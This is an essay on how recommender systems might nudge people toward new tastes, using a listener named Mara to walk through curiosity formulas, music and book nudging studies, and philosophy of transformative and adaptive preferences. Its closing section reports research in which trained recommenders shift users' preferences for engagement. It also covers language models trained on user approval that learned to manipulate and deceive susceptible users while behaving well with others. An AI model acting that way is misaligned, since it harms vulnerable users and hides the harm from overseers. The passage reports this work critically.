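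That calculation leaves out what Mara wants to know. According to Li and Tuzhilin, a bandit explores an item because the platform has little information about how the person will respond, whereas a curiosity-based system picks an item because the person can see that there is something to learn from it. The two can lead to opposite recommendations. If Mara has skipped a hundred jazz tracks, a bandit is unlikely to try another, even if a film she saw last night has made her curious about jazz. It may give a large bonus to a pop song by an unknown band, although she has no particular wish to hear it.

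Exploration meant to improve the system can still benefit the listener later, since better information may lead to better recommendations. But she has to hear songs she didn't want, while the company gets the data straight away. The service can also combine the two methods, using the bandit to decide when to explore and a measure of curiosity to decide what to play.

### A formula for curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin have turned the information-gap theory into a formula that a recommender can calculate from a person's history. It uses three quantities:

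- The gap, *g*, is the distance between the item and what the person currently knows. As in matrix factorization, the software represents both as lists of numbers, and it then measures how far apart the lists are.
- The surrounding context, *f*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of what the person has already consumed lies close to the item. The first related items count most. If one related record raised *f* from 0 to 0.5, a second equally close one would raise it to 0.75, and a third to 0.875.
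- The reference gap, *τ* (the Greek letter tau), is the size of gap that the person has grown used to. It is an average of the gaps in their history, with recent ones counting more.

The formula is:

Curiosity = *f* × exp(−(*g* − *τ*(1 − *f*))² / 2*σ*²)

The "exp" part equals 1 when the gap is *τ*(1 − *f*) and falls towards 0 as the gap moves away from that value in either direction. The constant *σ* (sigma) sets how quickly it falls. So *τ*(1 − *f*) is the gap that provokes the most curiosity, and *f* is the most curiosity that any gap can provoke.

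Suppose the gap between the guitar record and what Mara knows is 2, her reference gap is 4, and *σ* is 1.2. The result then depends on how much related music she has heard.

| Related listening, *f* | Best gap, *τ*(1 − *f*) | Curiosity about the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.49 |

With no related listening, she can't tell what she is missing, and with a little, she is slightly curious. When *f* is 0.5, the record is at exactly the right distance. At 0.8 she could be more curious than before, but about something closer, as a film scholar may care about small differences between two directors' versions of a scene. These figures keep the gap at 2 to show the effect of *f* alone, but in practice hearing related music would probably shrink the gap too.

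Her curiosity also depends on what she has listened to recently. If she had spent the past week on familiar pop, her reference gap might fall from 4 to 2. With *f* at 0.5, the best gap would then be 1, and her curiosity about the record would drop from 0.50 to 0.35. The novelty rating in the earlier example, fixed at 1 for the guitar record, would not reflect this change.

Li and Tuzhilin derive the formula from five axioms drawn from Loewenstein's theory and four added conditions on the curve's shape. The axioms require that curiosity vanish without related knowledge, and that the best gap shrink as a person learns and grow after bolder choices. Infinitely many formulas would satisfy the axioms alone. The added conditions narrow these to a simple one with a single constant, *σ*, to estimate, so the exact figure of 0.12 means less than the general pattern.

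The system recommends items by combining a curiosity score with an ordinary prediction of relevance. The company sets the score's overall weight. The system also estimates how strongly each person responds to items that score high on curiosity, by checking whether they engaged more with those items than with others of the same predicted relevance.

### What people reported and what they clicked

Li and Tuzhilin first compared the formula with what people reported feeling. Each participant saw 15 film recommendations, with a poster, title, genre and short description, and rated their curiosity about each on a seven-star scale. The researchers kept the answers of 283 people who passed an attention check, which gave them 4,245 ratings.

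The formula's results had a correlation of 0.598 with the ratings, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is fairly strong, but two older measures did slightly better. One based on unexpectedness reached 0.603, and one that gives each person a single ideal level of surprise reached 0.611. The new formula did better than both, at 0.636, only when the researchers used the gap sizes they had designed into the study instead of those the software had calculated, and a real service has to calculate them. A version that represented the films differently reached 0.621, so better representations may help.

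The survey better supports the theory's prediction that curiosity rises and then falls as the gap grows. Curiosity averaged only 1.41 stars for films with no related context and 1.48 for an imaginary film as similar as possible to one the participant already loved. Between these extremes, it peaked at a gap of 2.80 for films with little surrounding context and 1.87 for films with more, as the theory also predicts. The peak came at larger gaps for people who had recently watched films outside their comfort zone. Perceived novelty, by contrast, was associated with lower curiosity across the study, no doubt partly because the researchers had included films that meant nothing to the participants.

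One of the survey's tests is unconvincing. The theory assumes that an item's popularity and presentation don't affect curiosity when the three quantities are equal. To test this, the researchers compared two films that differed in popularity and framing, and found average curiosity of 1.61 and 1.60. But people were hardly curious about either film, so there was little curiosity for a better presentation to increase. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with headlines and commercials that provoke curiosity by withholding information.

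The next tests used existing records from the review site Yelp, the film-rating site MovieLens and the Chinese video service Youku. On all three, adding curiosity helped the software predict what people went on to choose. With MovieLens data and one standard ranking model, the film a person chose next was among the top ten recommendations 49.5% of the time, up from 42.2%. The recommended films also differed more from one another, and the average distance between them rose from 0.260 to 0.378. But the share of films that the person would not have expected rose only from 70.1% to 70.6%. Because the test measures how well the software predicts choices people had already made, it can't show that curiosity led anyone to a new interest.

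The field experiment could at least show whether recommendations changed behaviour. It ran for a month in 2021 on one of Asia's largest video-streaming platforms, with more than 500 million monthly users. The researchers randomly assigned 516,201 people to either the platform's existing recommender or the same recommender with a simplified curiosity measure added. The new version raised the share of recommendations that people clicked by 2.75 percentage points and the share of videos they finished by 1.97 points. It also added 0.71 minutes of viewing per recommendation, or about 37 minutes per person over the month. The company has since adopted the system.

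The extra clicks can't account for most of that time. The platform's videos last about three minutes on average, so 2.75 more clicks per 100 recommendations would add roughly 8 minutes of viewing, but the reported gain is 71 minutes. The rest may have come from longer videos or from people watching more of what they clicked.

The new system's effect on clicks also varied widely between groups. It was 11.46 percentage points higher for people under 30, and 13.84 points lower for people over 60, than for users who hadn't given their age. Because these figures are relative, they don't show how many clicks the system gained or lost among older users overall, but Li and Tuzhilin warn that it can backfire with people who prefer familiar content. They attribute the age pattern to older people's weaker taste for exploration. However, the effect was also 9.15 points lower in the largest cities than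 among users with no city on record, which the theory doesn't obviously explain. People with longer and more recent viewing histories responded more strongly, as the theory predicts.

### Next door to what a person knows

If Mara's history contains nothing like Malian guitar, *f* is 0 and so is the record's curiosity score, whatever the other numbers are. The formula would not have chosen the record she came to love directly. It could reach it only in steps, perhaps from pop to acoustic blues and then to Malian guitar, with each step creating the context for the next. That may be a good way to learn about music, but it leaves out anything the system can't connect to her past, and those connections depend on how the software represents the music.

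The formula can even favor songs very close to what a listener already knows. Take a 1990s pop song that Mara has never heard, with *f* at 0.9 and a gap of 0.4. With the same reference gap of 4, the best gap is also 0.4, so the song scores 0.90, while the guitar record scored 0.50 at its ideal distance. This fits Loewenstein's view that people grow more curious about the subjects they know best. A company could therefore maximize this kind of curiosity and still run something close to a confirming recommender.

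The service also has a record only of what Mara has played on it. If she grew up next door to a Malian guitarist, her listening history doesn't show it, and the software will underestimate her curiosity. If she played a song ten years ago and forgot it, the formula still treats it as familiar.

A few words of explanation might supply the missing context faster than a series of stepping stones. Language models can easily write such explanations, and the greener-shopping study mentioned earlier used them to explain recommended products. A language model could also read a description of Mara's tastes, name an interest close to them and state the connection in a sentence, for example that many listeners hear a likeness between Malian guitar and the blues. She would then have a question before the music started. Li and Tuzhilin's measure would not include the effect of that sentence, though, because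 it counts only what a person has watched or played.

A more serious problem is how to judge success. The field experiment measured clicks, finished videos and minutes, and the researchers estimated that the system could bring in more than $100 million a year in extra revenue. They didn't ask viewers whether they valued what they had found, or check whether any new interest lasted. Even the estimate of how strongly each person responds to curiosity comes from their engagement, so the system may identify people who find it hard to leave a question unanswered.

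Ten and colleagues describe a trap of this kind for learners drawn to whatever they half understand. Such a learner could forever watch a screen flicker at random between black and white, because its predictions of the next color stay unreliable however long it watches. A feed of unresolved gossip might hold a person in much the same way. If Mara clicked on a video out of curiosity, watched it to the end and wished she hadn't, the video would still count as a success on all three measures.

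## Whether nudged interests last

Mara first tried the guitar record, then returned to it unprompted, then came to value it on reflection. Studies often fail to distinguish these outcomes, though one can easily occur without another. People try many things only once. They can return every night to celebrity clips they wish they didn't watch, or be very glad they saw a four-hour film they will never watch again.

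### How a taste forms

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy used the term "consumption capital" for the ability to enjoy a kind of art, which grows with each experience of it. Knight points out in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* that the standard version of their idea leaves out the later decline in enjoyment, so under it nobody could ever tire of a song by playing it too often. His own model, published in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026, includes this decline.

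Part of that capital seems to be learning to notice differences. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) recruited 110 people from Italy, Portugal and Spain who knew little electronic music, and sent each of them a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard many styles of electronic music, and the other heard only trance, a fast, energetic style. At the start, 79% of the varied group rejected the idea that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After the mixes only about half did, and the figure was much the same four weeks later. The trance group's answers hardly changed. Both groups also came to see electronic music as more varied, though the change was larger in the varied group. Someone who has learned to notice that variety has more to listen for in the next track, whether or not they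 like it yet.

Satiation affects both old and new favourites. If Mara tires of 1990s pop, the guitar record has less competition, but she can tire of that too. In *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), Knight says he loved many of the songs Spotify found for him until it repeated them so often that he couldn't stand them. But someone who tires of a song can still like its style. Nautilus describes an analysis of more than 540 million plays on Last.fm over 15 years, which found that people in middle age and beyond still tried some new music but frequently went back to the styles of their youth.

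### Getting people to try something

Nudges can prompt a first step toward the unfamiliar. For *Beyond the comfort zone*, Pires Alves (2023) recruited 1,064 people through a Brazilian book site, most of them young women who already read a lot. They picked their favourite genres from a list of six, and an app then showed them 24 books, alternating between those genres and the others. For 520 people, every book from outside their favourite genres carried a label. The label gave a made-up number of people who had saved the book that day, the share of readers who liked it, a distinction such as a coming Netflix adaptation, or an endorsement from someone like Stephen King. The other 544 people saw no labels.

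The labels raised the average number of books from non-preferred genres on people's reading lists from 1.38 to 1.68. The share of people who added at least one such book rose from 75% to 85%. The lists hardly grew, so the nudged books partly replaced books from favourite genres. Choosing also took longer, about 5.5 minutes instead of 4.2.

People who saw the labels liked the app slightly less. Among the 762 who answered a questionnaire, average satisfaction was 4.10 out of 5 with the labels and 4.25 without them, and the intention to use the app again was 4.31 against 4.48. People who saw the labels also thought the books matched their interests a little less well (4.06 against 4.24), though chance could more easily explain that difference. Readers with the same favourite genres had received the same recommendations, so perhaps the labels drew their attention to books they would otherwise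 have skimmed past. The differences are small, and because the questionnaire had twelve questions, some may be due to chance. They still matter, because the company wants people to keep using the app, and people who delete it can't discover unfamiliar books through it.

The study ended with the questionnaire. Adding a book to a reading list shows an intention to read it, but most keen readers list more books than they will ever read. *RecField* (2026) has a similar limit. In this experiment, 57 people organized films on a screen, some with recommendations and some without. Those with recommendations rated the films they saved higher for broadening their preferences, but more of those films were ones they hadn't seen, so they were predicting that their tastes would broaden.

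A good introduction may help people get past the first few unpromising minutes. *Let me introduce you*, a user study of songs outside listeners' usual preferences, attributes the effect of introductions to absorption in a story and closer thought about the song. Either might give Mara a reason to finish the record, but a label showing that 90% of listeners liked it would not.

### What remains after a few weeks

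In an early experiment by Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen, a default setting led people to explore music further from their tastes, but the experiment lasted a single session. Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, then followed people for six weeks. Each participant chose one of 13 genres to explore, from a list with the most distant genres at the top, and received a playlist from it. The software chose tracks with this formula:

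Score = *w* × fit with the listener's taste + (1 − *w*) × typicality of the genre

The nudge was the starting value of *w*, which was 0.8 for some people and 0.2 for others. As an invented example, suppose Mara chose blues. One track fits her taste at 0.9 but is only 0.3 typical of blues, and another fits at 0.2 and is 0.9 typical. With *w* at 0.8, the track that suits her scores higher, 0.78 to 0.34. With *w* at 0.2, the typical blues track scores higher, 0.76 to 0.42. From the second session on, participants could change *w* with a slider.

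A week later, people who had started with the more typical playlist set the slider further from their own tastes than the others did, but the difference then faded. Enthusiasm also declined. While 86% of people played the first playlist more than once, only 55% replayed the third. Of the 338 people who completed the first two sessions, 251 completed all four.

At the end of the six weeks, participants' most-played Spotify tracks were slightly closer to the chosen genre, by 0.034 on a scale running roughly from 0 to 1. The shift was larger for those who had started with the typical playlist, so the nudge may have still affected what people heard after it had stopped affecting the slider. But Liang and Willemsen had asked participants to listen to the playlists, and those plays could have changed the list of most-played tracks. Every participant also used the tool, so the researchers couldn't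 rule out outside causes.

The electronic music experiment ended with four weeks in which the researchers sent nothing, a rarer design. Porcaro and colleagues measured openness by how much electronic music people said they were willing to listen to. Openness rose slightly during the weeks of daily mixes, but four weeks after the mixes stopped, it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. The researchers conclude that exposure strongly influences openness but that this influence fades quickly. So in the varied group, a new belief about the genre lasted longer than the extra willingness to listen to it.

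Participants remembered a bigger change. When the study ended, they rated their openness at 2.94 out of 5 before it and 3.48 afterwards. People looking back may exaggerate how much they have changed, particularly when they know what a study is about. That is a problem for measuring value on reflection by asking people once, at the end.

In the same experiment, people were sometimes curious about music they didn't much like. The varied group seemed to like the mixes somewhat less than the trance group did, yet they opened the accompanying playlists more often, with a median of 15 openings per session compared with 9. Some looked up the tracks even after sessions they disliked.

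A small experiment suggests that how people are introduced to a genre matters. In *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose an unfamiliar genre, then gave them six batches of 20 songs within 14 days. One group got songs from the new genre immediately. Two other groups started near their existing tastes and approached the genre through chains of similar songs. For one of these two groups, the software also used likes and dislikes to identify which chains were working.

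It did so by keeping a running score for every chain. Each chain started with one imaginary like and one imaginary dislike, which gave it an estimated success rate of 50%. A real like raised that to two out of three, or 67%. Other chains with similar songs at the same stage got partial credit for that like. A similarity of 0.8 added 0.8 of a like, raising the estimate to 1.8 out of 2.8, or 64%. The software could therefore learn about many chains from a few reactions.

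People who approached the new genre gradually ended with an average affinity for it of 4.87 out of 7, compared with 1.94 for those who went straight to it. They also liked 34% of the songs they heard from that genre, compared with 12%. The group that went straight to the new genre had started out more interested in it but became less so. Learning from feedback seemed to help a little more, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on. Many of the other results are also uncertain, because only 21 people finished, six of them in the group that went straight to the new genre, and the participants included employees of a music video company.

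These results look inconsistent with Liang and Willemsen's, but that may be because the two experiments compared different things. Liang and Willemsen's participants were more satisfied with the typical playlist than the personalized one when the genre was far from their tastes. Both of those playlists stayed inside the new genre, whereas the gradual listeners began outside it. Mara might do best with a few steps from pop towards the blues, followed by typical blues songs rather than the ones that sound most like pop. Nobody has tested that combination on enough people to know.

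### What platforms learn in months

Platforms have the numbers that these experiments lack, but they seldom run experiments for long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. The platforms' experiments typically last between three days and three months, so the month that Li and Tuzhilin spent testing their curiosity measure was not unusual. Companies then estimate the longer-term effect from the short-term one.

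According to most of the participants, short tests usually show correctly whether a long-term effect will be positive or negative. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. In a test published in 2018, YouTube tried a more varied home page for more than four months. The change increased the number of people who watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew with time.

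More recent tests have found small gains from exploration. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that reasons about what a viewer might want to watch next, beyond what their history would predict. In a several-week test on a short-video platform with about 100 million users, it raised viewing time by 0.53% and the number of different videos people were shown by 0.51%. *ConAlign* (2026) describes how the Chinese video platform Kuaishou tried to recover interests that its usual training had suppressed. Variety increased, and the number of daily users rose by 0.069%.

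Google has built something close to the language model imagined earlier for Mara. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that groups the videos a person has watched by topic and passes some of their titles to a language model. The model describes the person's interests in words and proposes a new, related topic for each. A conventional recommender then finds videos to match. In live tests on a large video platform, the system increased both exploration and viewer satisfaction.

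Variety doesn't always hold attention, at least within one sitting. *WatchLens* (2026) compared two ways of choosing the videos listed beside the one a person was watching. People watched for longer when the list stayed in the same category than when it mixed five categories. They went back to the main feed more often with the mixed list. A company that judged variety by the length of each visit might drop it before any longer-term benefit appeared.

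Most of these measures can't show whether an interest lasts, because a person can return to YouTube every day without returning to the subject it introduced. Two measures come closer. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a podcast recommender that aims for listening over 60 days. Waiting 60 days to learn about each new show would be too slow, so the software updates its estimate as partial results arrive. In a live test, it shifted recommendations towards recent shows that did keep their listeners. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) measured whether people on Pinterest went back to images they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million people in each group, a system trained to encourage this raised return clicks by 0.95% to 1.42%. Neither measure separates a new interest from an old one, such as Mara's interest in 1990s pop.

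Old interests may not last either. Over six months, the TikTok users in *Counting How the Seconds Count* spent only 22% of their viewing time on their top five topics. If most topics come and go, a nudged interest that fades after a month may be no more fragile than the rest. The feed could also cause the fading, if it stops showing a topic before the person loses interest in it.

### When favourites go stale

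If tastes take years to form, even a four-month test may stop too early. Knight built his model around this possibility. Suppose Mara has heard so much pop that each further month of it gives her an enjoyment of 3 out of 10. Malian guitar would give her 1 in the first month, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and 8 in the fourth. After two months, she would have a total of 6 from staying with pop and 5 from switching. After three months the totals would be 9 and 11, and after four they would be 12 and 19. A company that tested the switch for only two months would reject it, even if it measured her enjoyment accurately.

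Knight calls this myopia. It affects even a service that accounts for how familiarity works, if the service plans over too short a period. In his other mechanism, the service mistakes the cause of a preference. It may attribute Mara's enjoyment of pop to the music alone, when her enjoyment partly reflects how often the service has played it. The feedback loop described earlier then confirms the service's estimates, and the service could correctly predict her boredom for years without detecting that it was the cause.

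The simulations, which Dolan says Knight ran 1,000 times, show a pattern called "straddling". The software plays a good item until the listener tires of it, switches to a poor one just long enough to confirm that it is poor, and then switches back. It never learns that the listener would enjoy the good item again after a break from it.

Moderate errors in prediction improved the simulated listeners' long-run satisfaction. In Mara's case, one lucky error might be enough. If the service overestimated her score for guitar music and played it for a month, her true score would rise to 4, and the service would then choose it over pop without further errors. Errors also make the service play overplayed favourites less often. Beyond a certain point, larger errors lower satisfaction because the software ignores its data about the listener.

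The model had no human participants, and much of the result follows from its assumption that enjoyment rises and then falls with exposure. Knight's main illustration is hip-hop, which took about two decades to become the best-selling music in the United States. He argues that a modern recommender might have dropped it after a few weeks of poor results. That is plausible, but hip-hop also spread through parties, friends and record shops, which a streaming service wouldn't have eliminated.

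The Netflix experiment seems to point the other way, since the more accurate recommender spread viewing beyond the biggest hits. Aridor and colleagues explain that better software can learn more from limited data, so it relies less on popularity. But their experiment lasted 60 days, and a title can be new to someone without being in an unfamiliar style. Knight's claim is about years, so neither this experiment nor the agreement between two-week and two-month results at Netflix really tests it.

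His argument is also a better case for deliberate exploration than for bad software. Random errors would help Mara only when they happened to lead to music she could learn to love. A service that kept its accurate predictions but set aside some plays for unfamiliar styles, and repeated each style enough to give it a chance, should do better than one that guessed wrong more often.

### Opposing political views

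Someone who dislikes Malian guitar at first usually has no reason to defend the dislike, but political opinions are tied to parties, friends and ideas about who is to blame. Repetition may make the other side's arguments familiar without making them more welcome, and a reader who spends the time composing rebuttals could end up more hostile. Success is also harder to define with political recommendations. If Mara grows to love the guitar record, the recommendation has clearly worked, but a person can read an opposing column with care, learn something from it and reasonably keep the same opinion.

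People may be more willing to look at such material than their clicks suggest. *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan, 2026) reports one study in the United Kingdom and three in the United States. In both countries, people's ideology was more closely associated with what they engaged with than with what they paid attention to. A recommender that learns mainly from likes and shares would underestimate how much people read from the other side. But people can read such material without being persuaded by it, or even thinking better of those who wrote it.

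Another approach, bridging-based ranking, favours posts that win approval from people who usually disagree. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, a preregistered experiment with 1,500 participants, found partial support for the idea that this promotes consensus. But a bridging system would tend to pass over the other side's most divisive arguments, which are often the ones a reader has never properly heard. It may therefore make a feed calmer without doing much to acquaint people with views they reject.

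### What none of these studies measures

Almost all the evidence on whether people return to what was recommended comes from periods when the recommendations were still arriving. If Mara's service keeps slipping guitar records between her pop songs, we can learn little from her plays about what she would do without those recommendations. In a better experiment, researchers would introduce the music to a random half of a large group, stop after a few months, and then follow both halves for a year or more. They would count the people who searched for the music by name, played it on another service or bought a concert ticket. The electronic music study stopped its recommendations but had no comparison group. The platform tests have comparison groups, but their reported gains were measured while the systems were still running.

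These studies also don't measure whether people are glad of a new interest years later. Because people look back on change too favorably, researchers would need to ask them before the nudge, soon after it and again much later, and compare the answers. They would also need to ask what the new interest replaced. Nudged readers in the book study added fewer books from the genres they already loved, and nobody knows whether they missed those books. Even a complete record would not settle whether a lasting change was good, because when Mara says she is glad, she is judging by a taste the service helped to form.

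## Which preferences should judge a change of taste

Mara's love of Malian guitar is an endogenous preference, meaning that the process that satisfies it also produced it. The service that plays her the music taught her to want it. If her later enjoyment were enough to justify this, it would also justify any other change of taste she came to enjoy, including getting hooked on celebrity clips.

Suppose she rates both kinds of music out of 10, once before she first hears the guitar record and again when she has come to love it.

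| | Pop | Malian guitar |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Mara | 8 | 2 |
| Later Mara | 5 | 9 |

Judged by the earlier Mara's preferences, the service has done badly, because it replaced music worth 8 to her with music worth 2, but by the later Mara's it has done well, because she now has a 9 instead of a 5. If both had to agree, the earlier Mara would veto the change, but once it had happened the later Mara would veto changing back, so this rule would favour whichever taste she currently has. Averaging gives pop 6.5 and guitar 5.5, which favours pop, but only if both Maras use the same scale, and someone who has learned to hear more in music may rate it more harshly. If neither Mara's preferences should decide, the standard has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from how the change came about or from whether the music does her any good.

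The earlier Mara isn't a neutral judge either. Her 8 for pop partly reflects the radio she grew up with and software that played her little else. Her 2 for guitar was a guess, since she had never heard any. People sometimes discover what they would have liked all along, and then the two sets of ratings don't really conflict. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* explains the lasting effect of the celebrities' bedtime videos this way. In its model, revising a policy is costly, so a platform may ignore small signs of what people like until a boost produces one too big to ignore. Nobody could tell from Mara's plays alone whether the service had changed her taste or discovered it.

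### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should count for so much when their circumstances may have shaped those wants. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. This is an adaptive preference, one that shifts, without the person noticing, to fit what they can get. Elster contrasted it with deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, and with learning from experience. One sign that a preference is adaptive is that it reverses when the options change. The fox will probably want grapes again if somebody lowers the branch, but someone who has lived in both the city and the country and prefers the country won't change their mind just because a city flat becomes available.

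Mara's contentment with pop on the first service resembles the fox's, but she could always have listened to Malian guitar. Elster suggested that necessity can't have shaped people's wish to do something if they are free both to do it and not to do it. Mara has both freedoms on either service, so his condition gives no reason to object to either taste. It seems too lenient for recommenders, because Mara, unlike the fox with the grapes, may not know what she is missing.

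Mara's new taste for guitar music isn't adaptive in Elster's sense, since the service never took pop away. His point about changing options is more useful. If she went back to pop as soon as guitar tracks stopped arriving, she had probably just adjusted to what was on offer. If she went looking for more guitar music, she may have learned something. But smokers go looking for cigarettes too, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a taste came from learning.

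### Choices that nobody can judge in advance

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a person with a single chance to become a vampire. Their friends and relatives have all become vampires and recommend it ecstatically. Their advice is hard to use because they now judge by vampires' tastes. Reviews of Malian guitar records have the same weakness if most come from people who already love the music.

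Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes Paul's definitions of two kinds of transformation. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it substantially changes their core preferences or how they experience being themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives falling in love for the first time as an example of both. Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, add that such experiences change what people care about in ways they can't fully anticipate, which limits how well anyone can plan for them.

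Hearing one guitar record is hardly like becoming a vampire. Mara can hear it in an hour or skip it in a second, and a new taste in music may not change her core preferences. But small changes can add up, particularly when similar software also selects her news. Unlike the would-be vampire, she never gets the chance to refuse the whole change, because a recommender never presents it to her as a decision.

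Paul finds some value in revelation, the discovery of what one's new life and new preferences are like. Rushton's *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience* quotes a passage in which Paul writes that even choices that bring hardship have this value. Revelation gives Mara a reason to try the record, whichever self is right about it. But it is also a reason to try almost anything, so it can't help a service decide what to recommend.

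Thaler and Sunstein proposed to judge nudges by whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that this test has no unique answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. If Mara had stayed with pop, she would rate pop 8 and guitar 2. Now that she has changed, she rates guitar 9 and pop 5, so both services pass the test. Paul and Sunstein think that comparing people's welfare directly might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious doubts about whether such different lives are comparable. By Mara's ratings, the guitar life would be better, 9 to 8.

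After Mara's taste changes, her ratings and clicks both come from the new taste being judged, so trusting ratings over clicks, as Anwar and colleagues do for temptation, doesn't help.

### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes a person who prefers to stay childless but would be delighted after adopting a child. If the government nudged them into adopting, they would approve afterwards, so the nudge would pass Thaler and Sunstein's test. This seems wrong to Pettigrew, because the government would have changed the person's goals and then taken credit for meeting them.

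He has a counterexample to fixing this by asking people beforehand as well. A second person values parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If they adopt, they will value these at 12 and 8. They prefer parenthood both before and after adopting, but they end up with a life they value at 12 when they could have had one they valued at 120. Something similar could happen with music. A listener might look forward to a course in criticism and never regret taking it, even though it leaves her enjoying almost nothing.

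Pettigrew proposes that people choose on behalf of all their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. In his example, he gives the present self three-quarters of the weight and the future self one-quarter. The second person then values parenthood at ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99, which is less than 120, so the nudge is illegitimate. The first person values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. Their weighted value for parenthood is ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, well above 12, so a nudge may be legitimate after all. To be legitimate, a nudge must lead to the option that the person's weighted values favour both before and after it.

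With the same weights, Mara values the switch to guitar at ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 9 = 3.75. If she would otherwise have kept rating pop at 8, the nudge fails. It would pass only if she gave her later self more than six-sevenths of the weight.

Pettigrew also allows people to give all their selves equal weight. Suppose Mara treats each month from the first hearing as one self, and rates guitar 2 in the first month and 9 in every later one. After seven months guitar's average is 8, level with pop, and from then on guitar is ahead. But her past selves count too, and if she includes ten earlier years of monthly selves who would have rated guitar 2, guitar takes about sixty years to catch up. The result depends on the weights, and a service with a record of every song Mara has skipped still has no record of how much she cares about her past or future selves.

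Pettigrew admits that many people have never settled such weights. In their case, he would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that the person would set the weights in its favour. Otherwise governments, and perhaps other actors with great power over people's lives, could shape what people want. He also points out that the test should cover whether people are glad that somebody nudged them, as well as whether they are glad of the result, since Mara could love guitar music and still mind how she came to it.

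### Working toward a value

These proposals treat the two Maras as rivals. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes aspirants, people who try to acquire new values that they only partly grasp. One example is a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. She can't yet listen out of love, so she relies on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which are provisional reasons that she expects to replace with better ones. She may have to promise herself a treat for staying awake through a symphony. She also suspects that her boredom is partly her own failing. On this view, the later self has authority because she understands the value that the earlier self was trying to grasp.

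Provoked curiosity can grow into an aspiration, but it isn't one yet. If Mara wonders who taught the guitarist, an answer will satisfy her curiosity, even if she has barely begun learning to love the music. Her curiosity still gives her a reason to listen again that she already understands, and it may last until she finds a better reason in the music.

The change is her own achievement only if she does some of that work. She might suspect that she is missing something, return to the record on evenings when pop would be more fun, and start choosing for herself what to hear next. If she just absorbed the taste while washing up, she might end with the same ratings of 5 and 9, but she would not have achieved the change herself.

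A change of taste can be an achievement even with outside help. Brown imagines a colleague asking a frustrated lawyer whether she always saw herself practicing law. The question starts the change, but the lawyer comes to want to be a painter only by thinking it over herself. A recommender leaves room for this if Mara has time to wonder about a track and look for the next one herself, but less room if the next track always arrives before she can.

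Callard's account doesn't imply that tastes acquired without effort are bad. Many people first heard their earliest favourite songs on a parent's radio and love them no less. Effort also isn't enough to make a change good, because a person could work hard at appreciating something worthless. The later self therefore deserves authority only if there was something in the music to appreciate.

### When changing people's tastes pays

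A recommender doesn't need a theory of the self to use Mara's month-by-month sum. Engineers might train it to maximize the total of her monthly satisfaction ratings. If it plans more than seven months ahead, it will switch her to guitar without being told to change her taste, because many slightly better months outweigh one bad one. The total would be the same if she had learned to give celebrity gossip a 9 instead.

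Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, demonstrated this incentive with simulated users. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and most users started near the same point. At certain other points users chose less randomly, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize engagement over a longer period, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward). The long-term recommender drove users strongly away from their original tastes and concentrated them in one region. The short-term recommender had a weaker effect of the same kind.

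The long-run recommender scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-sighted one. When the researchers scored the same choices by users' original tastes, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one got 1.99. They then trained a version that was also rewarded for suiting both users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by original tastes rose to 6.21.

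The researchers designed the simulation to show the incentive, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much of this happens in practice. The incentive doesn't particularly favour the unfamiliar. A taste can be easier to satisfy because more content exists for it, so a service with a million pop songs and a few hundred Malian records might do better to turn guitar lovers into pop lovers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) later found something similar in chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained language models on approval from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward it, even when only 2% of users were susceptible, and behaved properly with the rest. An average over all users could therefore hide the problem. This matters for any service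 that trains a language model on users' thumbs-up ratings and uses it to talk them into new interests.

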